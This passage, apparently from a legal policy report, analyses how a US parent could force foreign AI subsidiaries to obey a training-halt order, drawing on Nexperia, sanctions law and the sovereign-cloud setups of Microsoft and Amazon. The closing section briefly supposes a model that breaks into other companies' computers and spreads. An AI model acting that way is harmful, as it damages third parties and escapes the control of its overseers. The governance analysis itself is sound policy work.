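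Head office says the Chinese managers ignored lawful instructions and took seals and money they had no right to control. Nexperia repeated these accusations in May 2026 and added that the managers had refused wafers offered on ordinary commercial terms. The Chinese unit says the Dutch managers broke supply contracts and put their own interests before the company's.

In a statement published in 爱集微's *闻泰科技最新声明*, Wingtech called its loss of control of Nexperia unlawful and "the root cause" of the disruption. It accused Nexperia's head office of stalling while it built a supply chain without China.

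Wingtech's argument does not fully justify the Chinese managers' conduct. Even if the Dutch court was wrong to suspend Zhang, Nexperia B.V. remained the registered owner of the Chinese companies. The dispute was over whether the managers left in place by the Dutch court or Zhang and Wingtech could act for that owner. A local manager might reasonably have asked a court for directions, or kept the money in a neutral account until the dispute was settled. Telling customers to use a new account that head office could not see is harder to defend.

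The Dutch managers' case has a weakness too. They had gone to court to protect Nexperia as a whole, but within weeks they cut supplies to the plant that most of its shipments came from. They may have had no better way to avoid supplying wafers to a company that would not pay. The court-ordered investigation goes back to the end of 2023 and also covers the current interim management, according to Global Times' *Wingtech expresses strong dissatisfaction with Amsterdam Enterprise Chamber's latest ruling* (2026).

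### Rival orders from Amsterdam and Dongguan

In May 2026 Wingtech and Yuching sued in the Dongguan Intermediate People's Court under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. They named three Dutch companies in the Nexperia group and three executives, including Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive. They asked for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and a ruling requiring the defendants to get the minister's order revoked and the Dutch investigation and measures ended. If that failed, they asked for Nexperia's shares without payment.

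Nexperia's executives cannot end a Dutch court's investigation by themselves, so the plaintiffs' alternative demand matters more. Orrick suggests Wingtech was probably also trying to force a negotiation. In the first case under the same law, a foreign customer owed a Chinese shipbuilder $11.86 million and cited US sanctions as its reason not to pay. A Nanjing court seized the customer's vessel, and the two sides settled within 39 days of the lawsuit.

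Wingtech too obtained a seizure in August, when the Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, including the Dutch group's stakes in five Chinese companies. The freeze runs until August 2029 and prevents any sale or restructuring of those stakes. Nexperia replied that the freeze would not affect daily business, because it had "no control" over the Chinese companies anyway. This was true, but the freeze made it harder for head office to sell the companies or trade them away in a settlement.

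On 2 November the Dongguan court issued another order, which Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling intellectual property or other assets. Around the same time, Nexperia began a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech and three other defendants, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). Two of the defendants were Nexperia's own Chinese companies, which it accused of breaching internal agreements. Wingtech denied the allegations and said it had not been formally served (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

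On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its demands in the Dongguan litigation, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Those demands were an end to the Dutch investigation and the free transfer of Nexperia's shares. The court also barred Wingtech from using the Chinese order of 2 November to block asset sales or the search for new investors. Nexperia says the court called Wingtech's conduct an "abuse of law".

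Wingtech says most of these obligations carry a penalty of €5 million per violation or per day. The penalties are capped at €100 million for each obligation and €300 million in total. The ruling also covers Yuching, Nexperia China, Zhang and individual leaders of Wingtech.

On 16 November Wingtech said it would appeal. It called the ruling a cross-border anti-suit injunction (an order that forbids someone to sue in another country's courts) with no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). It also warned that anyone who helped violate the Chinese orders could be liable under Chinese law.

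Wingtech is probably right that it can ignore the ruling inside China. China and the Netherlands have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, and Chinese courts refuse to recognise foreign rulings that are not final or that violate China's sovereignty. But the Dutch court can reach property in the Netherlands without China's help. Dutch penalties normally go to the party that obtained the order, so Nexperia could try to collect them from Wingtech's European assets, the most valuable of which is probably Nexperia itself.

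A Chinese judgment would face the same limits in the Netherlands. Dutch courts do not recognize foreign judgments that violate Dutch public policy or contradict an earlier Dutch decision between the same parties, so they would probably refuse to enforce an order giving Wingtech all of Nexperia's shares. The Dongguan court could more easily transfer ownership of the Chinese subsidiaries, because their shares are registered in China.

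Each court will probably decide what happens to the companies on its own territory. According to Wingtech, the Dutch court's appointees have already proposed a similar split, a "Two Circles" structure in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. The appointees deny that they are currently seeking to divide the business. Wingtech rejected the idea as expropriation but said it was still willing to talk.

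### How an AI halt would differ

The Dutch minister wanted Nexperia's Chinese factory to keep producing, and nobody ordered it to stop. Head office cut off its wafers for its own reasons. A government enforcing an AI halt would have a simpler aim, since each day without training would be a success. It would not need the parent to resume normal work with the subsidiary afterwards, although the parent would want to.

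When the Chinese managers defied their direct owner, they also had the support of its owner, Wingtech. By November 2026 the Dutch court's appointees believed that Wingtech controlled the Chinese companies. The Delaware parent, by contrast, is at the top of its group. If the managers of its English subsidiary defied it, they would have no higher company to pay their legal costs or sue on their behalf, and nobody could plausibly dispute who spoke for the shareholder.

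Directors of an English subsidiary who defied their parent would also find it harder to keep control of the company than directors in China. English companies do not need a company seal, and a parent that had validly replaced the board could ask an English court to make the old directors hand over passwords and control of bank accounts. The court might grant an urgent order within a day or two. The parent would have less reason to expect this help from a Chinese court if Beijing regarded the US halt order as an attack on Chinese industry.

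A group with a Chinese AI subsidiary therefore needs to prepare before a halt order arrives. It can choose a legal representative who accepts the group's halt policy, and write into the articles a quick procedure for replacing that person. It can also divide custody of the seals, business licence and bank access so that no single manager controls them all. These steps would not override a Chinese government order, but they would make it harder for local managers to take over the company without such an order.

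## Laws that make a parent answer for its foreign subsidiaries

A parent whose foreign managers refuse a halt order could lose control of the subsidiary, as Nexperia lost control of its largest factory when its Chinese managers stopped obeying head office. The parent could also be fined at home for failing to carry out the order. Three laws already in force hold parents responsible for certain conduct by their foreign subsidiaries, and a halt law could copy any of them. Under US sanctions on Iran, the parent can be penalized whenever a subsidiary breaks the sanctions. US rules on investment in Chinese technology require the parent to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a violation, and EU sanctions on Russia require its "best efforts".

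### The US ban on dealing with Iran

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, forbids foreign companies that Americans own or control from "knowingly" doing business with Iran that would be illegal for an American. A company acts knowingly if it had reason to know what it was doing. Congress required this rule in the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012.

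An American company owns or controls a foreign company if it holds at least 50 per cent of the shares, holds most of the board seats, or "otherwise controls the actions, policies, or personnel decisions" of that company. The last test could cover an American investor with a 30 per cent stake if the foreign company needs the investor's approval for every important decision.

The rule applies expressly to companies "established or maintained outside the United States". Adding this phrase to the July text of the FRONTIER Act would largely remove the English company's argument that "each affiliate" covers only domestic companies.

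If the subsidiary breaks the rule, OFAC can fine the American parent without showing that the parent knew or was careless. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The 2012 Act exempted parents that sold the subsidiary, or ended their business with it, by 6 February 2013. A parent that sells now remains liable for the subsidiary's violations before the sale, but not for later ones.

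The rule has exceptions for a Caspian gas project and for US intelligence work, but none for a subsidiary whose own country forbids it to comply. The EU's blocking statute has covered the 2012 Act since 2018. A German subsidiary could therefore break EU law by turning away an Iranian customer because of the US rule, or get its American parent fined by serving that customer. The subsidiary can apply to OFAC for a licence, but OFAC does not have to grant one.

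In practice OFAC considers the parent's efforts when it sets the penalty. In 2019 the American company Kollmorgen paid only $13,381 over work that its Turkish affiliate did in Iran. Kollmorgen had trained the affiliate's staff and told them to stop dealing with Iran, but local managers hid the work from the parent. But in 2020 Berkshire Hathaway paid about $4.1 million because a Turkish subsidiary sold less than $400,000 worth of cutting tools bound for Iran, although managers there had also concealed the sales.

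### The US outbound investment rule

*Actions of a controlled foreign entity* (US Treasury, 2024) requires an American parent to take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" its foreign subsidiary from making an investment that would be illegal for an American. The rule bars investments in companies with ties to China that work on certain semiconductors, quantum technologies or AI systems, but it does not bar anyone from training a model.

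For this rule to apply, a parent must hold more than half of the subsidiary's votes or of its board's voting power, although funds and partnerships have their own tests. An American company with exactly half of a joint venture would therefore usually fall outside this rule but not the Iran rule. Under US Treasury's *Controlled foreign entity*, a parent also counts everything its subsidiaries hold as its own. If the Delaware parent owned 60 per cent of an Irish company that owned 60 per cent of a Singaporean one, it would answer for both, although its indirect stake in the Singaporean company was only 36 per cent.

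To decide whether a parent took all reasonable steps, Treasury may consider:

- agreements between the parent and the subsidiary about complying with the rules
- whether the parent has governance or shareholder rights, and whether it used them
- regular training and internal reporting at both companies
- documented internal controls that the companies review periodically
- a documented process for testing or auditing those controls.

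Most of these steps help only if the parent takes them before a problem arises. On the day of a halt order, it would be too late to start training staff, but the parent could still use its votes.

The list is not exhaustive, and the US Treasury considers all the circumstances. The rule does not mention foreign law, so a parent could argue that a step was unreasonable because it was illegal in the host state. Treasury's *Outbound Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* lists failing to take all reasonable steps as a separate violation. The maximum penalties are the same as under the Iran rule.

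The parent has a stricter duty to report, which taking reasonable steps does not satisfy. The US Treasury's *Undertaking a notifiable transaction* requires a parent to report any investment its subsidiary makes that is legal but notifiable.

Treasury's first penalty under the programme was for breaching this duty. It fined Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000 for not reporting that a Chinese fund it controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics and AI company. The investment itself appears to have been legal, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) concludes that parents will be penalised even for investments they did not know about. The case gives no guidance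 on how much a parent must do to prevent a barred investment.

Congress wrote the programme into statute in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Act adds hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It also extends the programme beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026). Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new rules, and the current rules apply until the new ones take effect, as A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains.

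Treasury proposed the new rules in October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The proposal would keep the "all reasonable steps" duty but ban investment in developing any "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, regardless of how little computing power the system uses. It would also drop the criminal penalties from the regulations and let Treasury compel divestment, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

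Americans who work for foreign companies may also not "knowingly direct" a barred investment. An American director can avoid liability by taking no part in the decision. Under the proposed rules, this would mean staying out of recommendations and negotiations as well as the final vote, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026).

A halt law should not copy this approach. Keeping Americans out of the decision helps to block an investment, because an investment goes ahead only if somebody approves it. But a training run continues until somebody stops it, so if the American directors of the English company withdrew from the discussion, the board might lose its only votes for stopping.

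### The EU's "best efforts" duty

In June 2024 the EU added Article 8a to Regulation 833/2014, its main set of trade sanctions on Russia. European companies must "undertake their best efforts" to ensure the companies they own or control outside the EU do not undermine the sanctions, according to National Law Review's *Article 8a Best Efforts Explained*. EU guidance normally treats a 50 per cent holding as ownership, and the power to appoint most of the board as a sign of control. Each member state sets its own penalties.

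Article 8a binds only the parent. If a German company's Turkish subsidiary sells machine tools to Moscow, the subsidiary does not break EU law, but the German company may break it by letting the sale happen. The EU can therefore influence foreign subsidiaries without claiming to regulate them directly. The European Community objected when the United States claimed to regulate foreign subsidiaries directly in 1982.

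In guidance published in November 2024, the European Commission explained that best efforts are all actions that are "suitable and necessary" to prevent the sanctions from being undermined, but only if they are feasible for the parent. Feasibility depends on the parent's size and especially on how much effective control it has, according to K&L Gates' *Article 8a Best Efforts Explained* (2025). Akin Gump's *Extraterritorial Application of EU Sanctions Targeting Russia?* notes that a parent may breach the duty if it fails to stop a subsidiary from using the parent's intellectual property to supply banned goods. In a halt, the equivalent would be leaving the subsidiary with access to the parent's model weights.

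Under the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, a parent is not responsible for a subsidiary if it has lost effective control for reasons it did not cause, such as another country's legislation. For example, in July 2023 the Russian government put Carlsberg's Russian brewery under state management, and the Danish parent could no longer tell it what to do.

Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the "Best Effort" Obligation under EU Sanctions* notes that the parent has no such excuse if it lost control because it assessed and managed its risks badly. Mondaq's *The EU Issues New FAQs Clarifying the Best Efforts Obligation* adds that the excuse also fails if the parent lost control because of risks that the subsidiary's own executives or employees took, including where the subsidiary is prosecuted under local law. The Commission's guidance does not bind the courts,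 which could be more lenient or stricter.

In August 2025 the Commission encouraged European parent companies to apply the same standard to all EU sanctions, but they are legally required to do so only for sanctions on Russia and Belarus, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU* (2025).

### What international lawyers agreed in 1995

The Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), a private association of scholars and judges, proposed limits on laws like these in *Obligations of Multinational Enterprises and their Member Companies* (1995). Under it, a state may impose "reasonable regulations" on a multinational whose parent is established there, including on what its subsidiaries do in other states. The regulations must be "part of a program of general application", and the state should try to avoid conflict with the law of the subsidiary's country.

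If two states' rules conflict, each state must weigh the other's interests. If the rules cannot be reconciled, "the greatest weight is generally to be given" to the law of the place where the activity happens or where the subsidiary is incorporated or established. For the English training run, English law is the law of both places.

The resolution is not binding, and it does not expressly allow a state to order a parent to use its votes. But a parent can hardly control its subsidiary's activity without using its powers over it, so a reasonable rule could presumably require the parent to use them. A statute that applied to every frontier developer would count as a programme of general application. A one-off letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June would be harder to defend.

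The two countries' laws would conflict only if English law forbade the company to stop, for example because a minister had directed it not to comply with the US order. If English law leaves the decision to the directors and allows the parent to overrule them, the group can obey both laws, so the English board's refusal alone does not create a conflict. In a conflict, the resolution would normally favour English law, and a halt law that copied the Iran rule would go too far. The word "generally" in the resolution leaves some room for exceptions, and an AI model that endangered people in both countries would be a good candidate for one.

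### What the Delaware parent would have to do

Suppose the Delaware parent asks its wholly owned English subsidiary to stop the training run, and the English board refuses because it thinks the model is safe and valuable. The parent's legal duty at that point depends on which existing law Congress copied.

| | Iran rule | Outbound investment rule | Article 8a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule or replace the board? | Not expressly, but the parent is liable while the run continues | Yes | Yes |
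| Cut access to weights and chips? | Not expressly, but the parent is liable while the run continues | Probably, if it would help to stop the run | Yes, if it would help to stop the run |
| Sell the subsidiary? | Ends liability for later conduct only | Probably not | Probably not |
| Does an English ban on stopping excuse the parent? | No, unless the US grants a licence | Probably, once it has tried every reasonable lawful step | Yes, to the extent that the ban removes its control and it did not cause the ban |
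| When has it done enough? | When the run stops | When no reasonable step is left | When no feasible step is left |

Under any of these laws, the parent should immediately cut off access to its own weights and chips, then sign a special resolution and appoint enough new directors to outvote the existing ones that same afternoon. If the new majority stopped the run that evening, the parent would probably face no penalty under either efforts duty. Under a law modelled on the Iran rule, it could still be fined for the hours the run continued before it was stopped.

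Selling the subsidiary would be a poor response to a halt order, because the buyer could finish the training run and the US government would no longer have an American parent to put pressure on. A sale made some sense in the Iran case because it ended American involvement in the trade. Selling the English company would also take too long. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer normally needs government approval to acquire more than a quarter of a company doing certain AI work, and the first review can take 30 working days. A halt law should therefore not accept a sale as compliance unless the run has already stopped and the buyer is bound not to restart it.

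In the earlier example, the parent's hardest decision would be whether to cover the £90 million shortfall from abandoning the run. Neither "all reasonable steps" nor "best efforts" makes clear whether a parent must pay that much. The EU test takes the parent's size into account, so a large developer might have to pay where a small one would not. A halt law could avoid this dispute by requiring the parent to cover the cost of a pause, which is much cheaper than abandoning the run.

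Under a law that copied the Iran rule, the parent would weigh the fine against the cost of paying the creditors. The fine might be limited to $377,700 per violation, because a training run has no obvious transaction value to double, and the parent might prefer to pay the fine. At the $10 million a day in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, defying orders that lasted 135 days could cost $1.35 billion even if each day counted as a single violation, so paying the creditors would be far cheaper.

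If a British minister forbade the English company to comply with the US order, the parent could still take other steps, such as withholding its weights and asking the minister to withdraw the direction. Under the EU test, US officials could also ask whether the parent had caused the problem itself, for example by giving the subsidiary its own copy of the weights without keeping a way to disable it.

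### Strict liability or a duty to try

Strict liability, as in the Iran rule, gives a parent a strong reason to act quickly. A parent that only had to try to stop a training run might spend the first day asking lawyers whether it would be reasonable to replace the directors, while the run continued. If it were liable until the run stopped, it would have good reason to replace them without waiting for that advice. It would also want to prepare, for instance by getting the English board's permission in advance to pause runs in an emergency.

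But the threat of a fine cannot make a parent do something it has no power to do. It also does little to stop a run the parent does not know about, although it may encourage closer supervision. Strict liability could also delay the government's response. If the parent must pay however hard it tried, it admits a violation by telling officials that the English board has refused. It might therefore keep quiet for a day while it tries to fix the problem, and officials would lose a day they could have used to call London. OFAC reduces this problem by giving credit for voluntary disclosure, but a parent cannot know in advance how much credit it will get.

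An efforts duty makes it safer for the parent to report that its subsidiary has refused to comply, and it fits better with the 1995 resolution because it can allow for host-state law. Its main weakness is that parents can use that law as an excuse, as Shell and BP did for part of the Rhodesian embargo. The EU addresses this well by not excusing a loss of control that the parent brought on itself. The other weakness is uncertainty, because a 45-day provisional halt order could expire long before anyone decided whether the parent's efforts had been reasonable.

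For a halt that must work within hours, it is probably best to combine strict liability with a duty to take reasonable steps, as the outbound investment rule does with its strict duty to report and its looser duty to prevent. The parent would be strictly liable for the steps it can take alone. A statute might give it one hour to cut off access to its weights, six hours to use its votes and until the end of the day to report any refusal. If the run continued after that, the parent would be liable only if it had failed to take some further reasonable step.

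The deadlines would have to reflect the host state's company law. A sole shareholder can sign a special resolution of an English company within six hours, but it cannot dismiss the management board of a German stock corporation. The statute could therefore require the parent to use whatever powers it has, and to tell the regulator in advance what those powers are. The regulator could also adopt the testing requirement from the outbound investment rule and make each developer rehearse a halt once a year, including at its foreign subsidiaries. A parent that could not pause its English subsidiary's run in a rehearsal would have time to change the articles or the shut-off system before a real order arrived.

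## AI and cloud subsidiaries with their own boards, assets and licences

A parent will struggle to stop a foreign subsidiary that can operate without it, whatever a halt law requires. Some American technology companies have made their European businesses less dependent on head office, mainly to reassure governments that worry about Washington ordering a shutdown. Microsoft has promised to challenge any such order in court, and Amazon has built a separate European cloud run by its own German companies. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also wanted more legal independence, but its owner refused.

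### What DeepMind's board could have refused

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. The options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's founders reportedly believed that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Alphabet had a financial reason to refuse, since it had funded the research for years and its group had waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019.

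A partial spin-out would have given DeepMind's board limited protection. Outside investors with more than a quarter of the votes could have blocked a special resolution telling the directors to stop a project. But if Alphabet had kept a simple majority, it could still have replaced the directors, and the investors would have had to argue in court that Alphabet had treated them unfairly.

The non-profit option could have given DeepMind much more independence from Alphabet. English non-profits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If Alphabet had held few or none of the members' votes, it could not have directed or dismissed the board, though it could still have stopped funding DeepMind or cut off its access to Google's chips. The board could also have stopped a project that Alphabet wanted to continue, which may have mattered more to the founders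 than being able to resist a halt.

DeepMind remained a separate English company after the talks failed and filed its own accounts for that year (*Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, 2022). Unless its articles are unusual, its directors can refuse an emailed request from California to stop work, but while the company is solvent they must obey a shareholders' special resolution. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a panel has no power over the company unless the articles or a contract grant it.

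Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that several engineers feared in August 2026 that losing co-founder Demis Hassabis meant the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy. That autonomy depends on how Google chooses to manage the laboratory, so losing it would not change the English directors' duties. But the loss could create a risk for executives in California if they began making decisions that belong to the English board.

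### Microsoft's promises to European governments

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to put its European data centres under a board made up only of European nationals. It also said it would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. If it lost in court, European partners would take over, using copies of its code stored in Switzerland.

The board started work on 26 June 2025. According to a Microsoft overview, its members are employees of Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, which owns all of Microsoft's European data-centre companies. Their nationality does not change their duties under Irish law. Microsoft's descriptions of the board do not mention any limit on the owner's right to instruct or replace it.

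The promise to go to court is more substantial because it is a contract term. In September 2025 Microsoft added it to the standard data protection terms for the European Commission and for national, federal and regional governments in the EU and several other European countries, including the UK. That list does not include private AI developers that rent computing capacity from Microsoft.

Microsoft has promised to fight an order in court, but that does not commit it to disobeying the order while the case continues. It could switch off a service and sue the same day. The promise would also be of little use in the first 45 days, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act mostly keeps provisional orders out of court.

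The backup plan matters if the lawsuit fails. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said he was confident of winning but that European partners would have the code if Microsoft lost, according to BGNES's *Microsoft announces its digital commitments in Europe*. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* noted that he did not specify which code. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) still said it "will store" the copies in Switzerland. That April, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel's (2026) progress report, *One year on*, described the board, the contract terms and a partnership with a German cloud company, but did not mention the Swiss repository.

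The delay could be important because a US order restricting software exports might stop Microsoft from sending anything to Switzerland. The copies are therefore useful only if they arrive before the order. Running an AI model also requires its weights, not only the code for running a cloud. Many of the models Microsoft offers belong to other developers, and Microsoft may have no right to pass their weights to a European partner.

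The German partner, Delos Cloud, belongs to the software company SAP. In November 2025 it signed an agreement with Microsoft to maintain services if sanctions restricted Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reported that Delos gained the right to use the necessary Microsoft code in an emergency. But Arvato Systems warned in *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025) that moving to Delos would be slow and complex and would not cover every Microsoft service. Arvato Systems is one of the companies behind Delos, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

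In October 2026 Microsoft announced that an outside European partner will oversee its engineers' remote access to customers' live systems in the EU, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Earlier descriptions had given that job to Microsoft's own staff in Europe. The change may affect a halt more than the board does, because head office could no longer act alone if an engineer in the US needed the partner's approval to log in and shut down a model.

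Microsoft also scheduled the general release of Foundry Local, which runs AI models on a customer's own hardware, for its November conference. Stanciuc reports that it can work fully offline. Neither Microsoft nor its Irish subsidiary can remotely switch off a model running on a customer's disconnected machine, so a halt order would need the customer's cooperation to take effect.

### Amazon's German companies

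Amazon has separated its European business more thoroughly. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026 as part of a €7.8 billion investment, according to InfoQ (2026). Four German limited companies (GmbHs) run it. One employs the operating staff, another owns the infrastructure, and a third holds the certificates that verify the identity of the cloud's services. The fourth, AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, owns the other three, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

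The managing directors must be EU citizens who live in the EU. Operating staff must live there too, and AWS is gradually moving to a workforce of only EU citizens. AWS says nobody outside the EU has operational control, and the cloud has separate billing, account and identity systems. An Amazon executive in Seattle should therefore be unable to shut the cloud down directly, and would have to get the German companies to do it.

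The managers of a German GmbH must normally obey a lawful shareholder resolution, which gives the owner a strong way to make a subsidiary stop. Amazon could instruct the managers of the top German company, who could then use that company's votes to instruct the three below it. AWS says the managers must act in the German company's interests, but in a solvent GmbH this duty does not normally let them ignore the owner. Staff contracts also require compliance with EU law, but EU law does not forbid obeying a US halt order unless the EU adds the American law behind the order to its blocking statute.

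The German company's articles may limit this power. AWS guarantees customers that it will follow a governance framework with "additional rights" for the managing directors and an advisory board. German law allows a GmbH's articles to restrict the owner's right to give instructions, so a veto over a shutdown could be a real obstacle. But a sole shareholder can normally change the articles. The change needs a notary and takes effect only once it is in the commercial register, which could take too long in an emergency. Removing the guaranteed rights could also breach Amazon's contracts with customers.

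The advisory board looks weaker than its name suggests. It has three Amazon employees and two independent members, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, describes the board's role as receiving briefings and giving the managers opinions. The board's advice could help managers justify asking the owner to reconsider an instruction, but it would not release them from a valid one.

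Replacing the managers might not be difficult either. One of the two, Stefan Hoechbauer, oversees the German company's governance and compliance and also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. His sales job suggests that Amazon can fill these posts with its own executives, though it does not make him disloyal to the German company. If a manager refused to carry out a halt, Amazon could dismiss him and appoint another EU citizen living in the EU.

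AWS explains that customers in the EU sign their contracts with an Amazon company in Luxembourg. The German companies do not have contracts with customers. If the cloud shut down, most claims for lost service would therefore reach the Luxembourg company first. This could make it easier for the German managers to obey a halt order, because they would have less reason to fear that these claims would bankrupt their own company.

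Amazon's technical claims are stronger than its legal ones. According to AWS, the cloud can operate "indefinitely" if it is cut off from the rest of the world. Staff who live in the EU have access to a copy of the source code, according to Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*. Turner, a journalist at Digit, reported that AWS also said the cloud could continue if the United States imposed restrictions. Global AWS teams still develop the services, so if the cloud were cut off for years, its staff would have to write their own updates. That would hardly matter in a halt lasting 135 days.

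These claims describe what the cloud could do without its parent's help, but they do not cover how its managers would respond if the parent ordered them to switch it off. The managers could shut it down within hours if they obeyed. If they refused, a halt could be very difficult, because Amazon would have few inputs to withdraw and would have to replace the managers or go to a German court.

Much of the public debate has concerned US demands for data. InfoQ reported doubts about whether the German structure could protect customers from these demands. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* reports that Microsoft told the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee such protection. Measures that protect against a demand for data may give no protection against a halt order. Encryption, for example, can prevent a cloud company from reading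 a customer's files, but it does not prevent the company from turning off the servers.

### What an AI subsidiary needs to keep working

An AI subsidiary whose board defies its parent's order to stop still needs all of the inputs below to keep training or running a model. For most of them, a different company or authority decides whether the subsidiary can keep them.

| Input | Who usually holds it | Can the parent withdraw it without the local board? |
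|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The parent, often with copies on the subsidiary's machines | Yes for access to its own servers; no for local copies, unless it holds the key |
| Code | The parent's shared repository, with working copies abroad | It can stop access and updates, but existing copies still work |
| Chips | A cloud provider, a data-centre company or the subsidiary | Only if the parent owns them or is the tenant |
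| Power | The data-centre operator, under a local supply contract | No, unless the parent operates the data centre |
| Staff | The subsidiary | No, except for employees on loan from the parent |
| Cash | The subsidiary's bank account or a group account | It can stop new funding, and may control money in a group account |
| Permits | The subsidiary or data-centre operator, from the host state | No, though the host state can |
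| Intellectual-property licences | The parent or another group company | Yes, if the contract allows it |

Controlling the weights may be the parent's best way to stop a subsidiary that runs a finished model, but it works poorly when the subsidiary is training a new model from scratch. The English company in the earlier example is creating new weights on computers it leases itself, so the parent may not have a copy, let alone the only one. The parent would have more control if it had required the company to encrypt its saved weights with a key held in California. If the parent withheld the key, training could continue until the machines next needed it, so a crash or restart could end the run.

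Microsoft lets cloud customers keep the master key to their data on their own hardware. A parent company could use the same technique to keep control of its AI subsidiary's copy of a model. It would need the local board's agreement to set up the system, but not to withhold the key.

Withholding money can put pressure on a subsidiary faster than one might expect. Many groups sweep their subsidiaries' bank balances into a central account every night, so an English company that appears to have plenty of cash may instead have a claim against its parent. The parent could freeze payments and leave the English company to sue. But if this left wages and suppliers unpaid, the directors might have to consider insolvency within weeks, and a parent that decided which bills to pay would risk becoming a shadow or de facto director.

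The parent has less power over rented chips, although the US government may have more. If the English company leases its computing capacity from another American group's subsidiary, US officials could send that group a separate order. Merely collecting rent probably would not count as acting in concert with the tenant under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, but many cloud companies would probably suspend the lease to avoid the risk.

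The host state mostly controls the electricity supply and permits. A British minister who wanted to stop the training run might be able to use these more easily than the parent could, while one who wanted it to continue could help the English company keep them. Staff can also decide the outcome. If the ten engineers who understand the run resign because they think the model is dangerous, the board may be unable to finish it even with money, chips and electricity.

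Local copies of a model would last longer than the wafer stocks that kept Nexperia's Chinese factory running, so a parent company should decide which inputs to keep under its own control before it sends any copies abroad.

### Carlsberg's beer licences

Carlsberg tried to use licences against Baltika, its Russian brewing company, after the Russian state took over Baltika's management in July 2023. That October Carlsberg gave notice, which did not require the new managers' consent, ending the licences that let Baltika make and sell the group's international brands. Carlsberg gave Baltika until April 2024 to use up its stocks.

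Baltika kept brewing after the notice. It still had its breweries, workers and Russian brands, and it fought Carlsberg over the licences in the Russian courts. In December 2024 Carlsberg sold Baltika in a management buyout, and the two sides settled their legal disputes. Withdrawing the licences may have helped Carlsberg in the negotiations, but it did not restore its control of Baltika.

An AI parent could have a similar problem if it ended a licence for weights that the subsidiary had already copied. Carlsberg could see whether its brands were still on Russian shelves, but a model running inside a private data centre may leave no public trace. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. The licence should therefore expressly require the subsidiary to stop using the weights and delete them on notice, and give the parent a right to inspect the machines.

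The promise would be much more useful in England than it was likely to be in Russia. An English judge could order the subsidiary to stop using the parent's weights without enforcing the US halt order, because the parent would be relying on its own contract. The order would not cover a model the subsidiary had built entirely from its own code and data.

### Protection from foreign orders, or an obstacle to an emergency stop

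European governments have good reason to want services that can survive an American order. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reported that the agreement between Microsoft and SAP came after the US sanctioned an international court in The Hague. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 was closer to an AI halt, and it affected customers whose governments had no say in the decision. A hospital that relies on an American model could reasonably want a local copy, a local operator and a board that will ask questions before switching the model off.

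Host states also have an interest in checking whether an order is about safety. If US officials stopped a model in London but let a competitor run a similar one in California, the English directors would have reason to suspect a commercial motive. A subsidiary with its own staff and computing capacity could keep operating while the two governments discussed the evidence.

But the same independence is dangerous if the order is justified. Suppose a model has started breaking into other companies' computers, and the parent finds out before anyone in Europe does. The subsidiary's board might spend days commissioning its own assessment while the model spread. Microsoft's promise to contest orders contains no stated exception for safety emergencies, and an offline copy would be no easier to stop because the order was justified.

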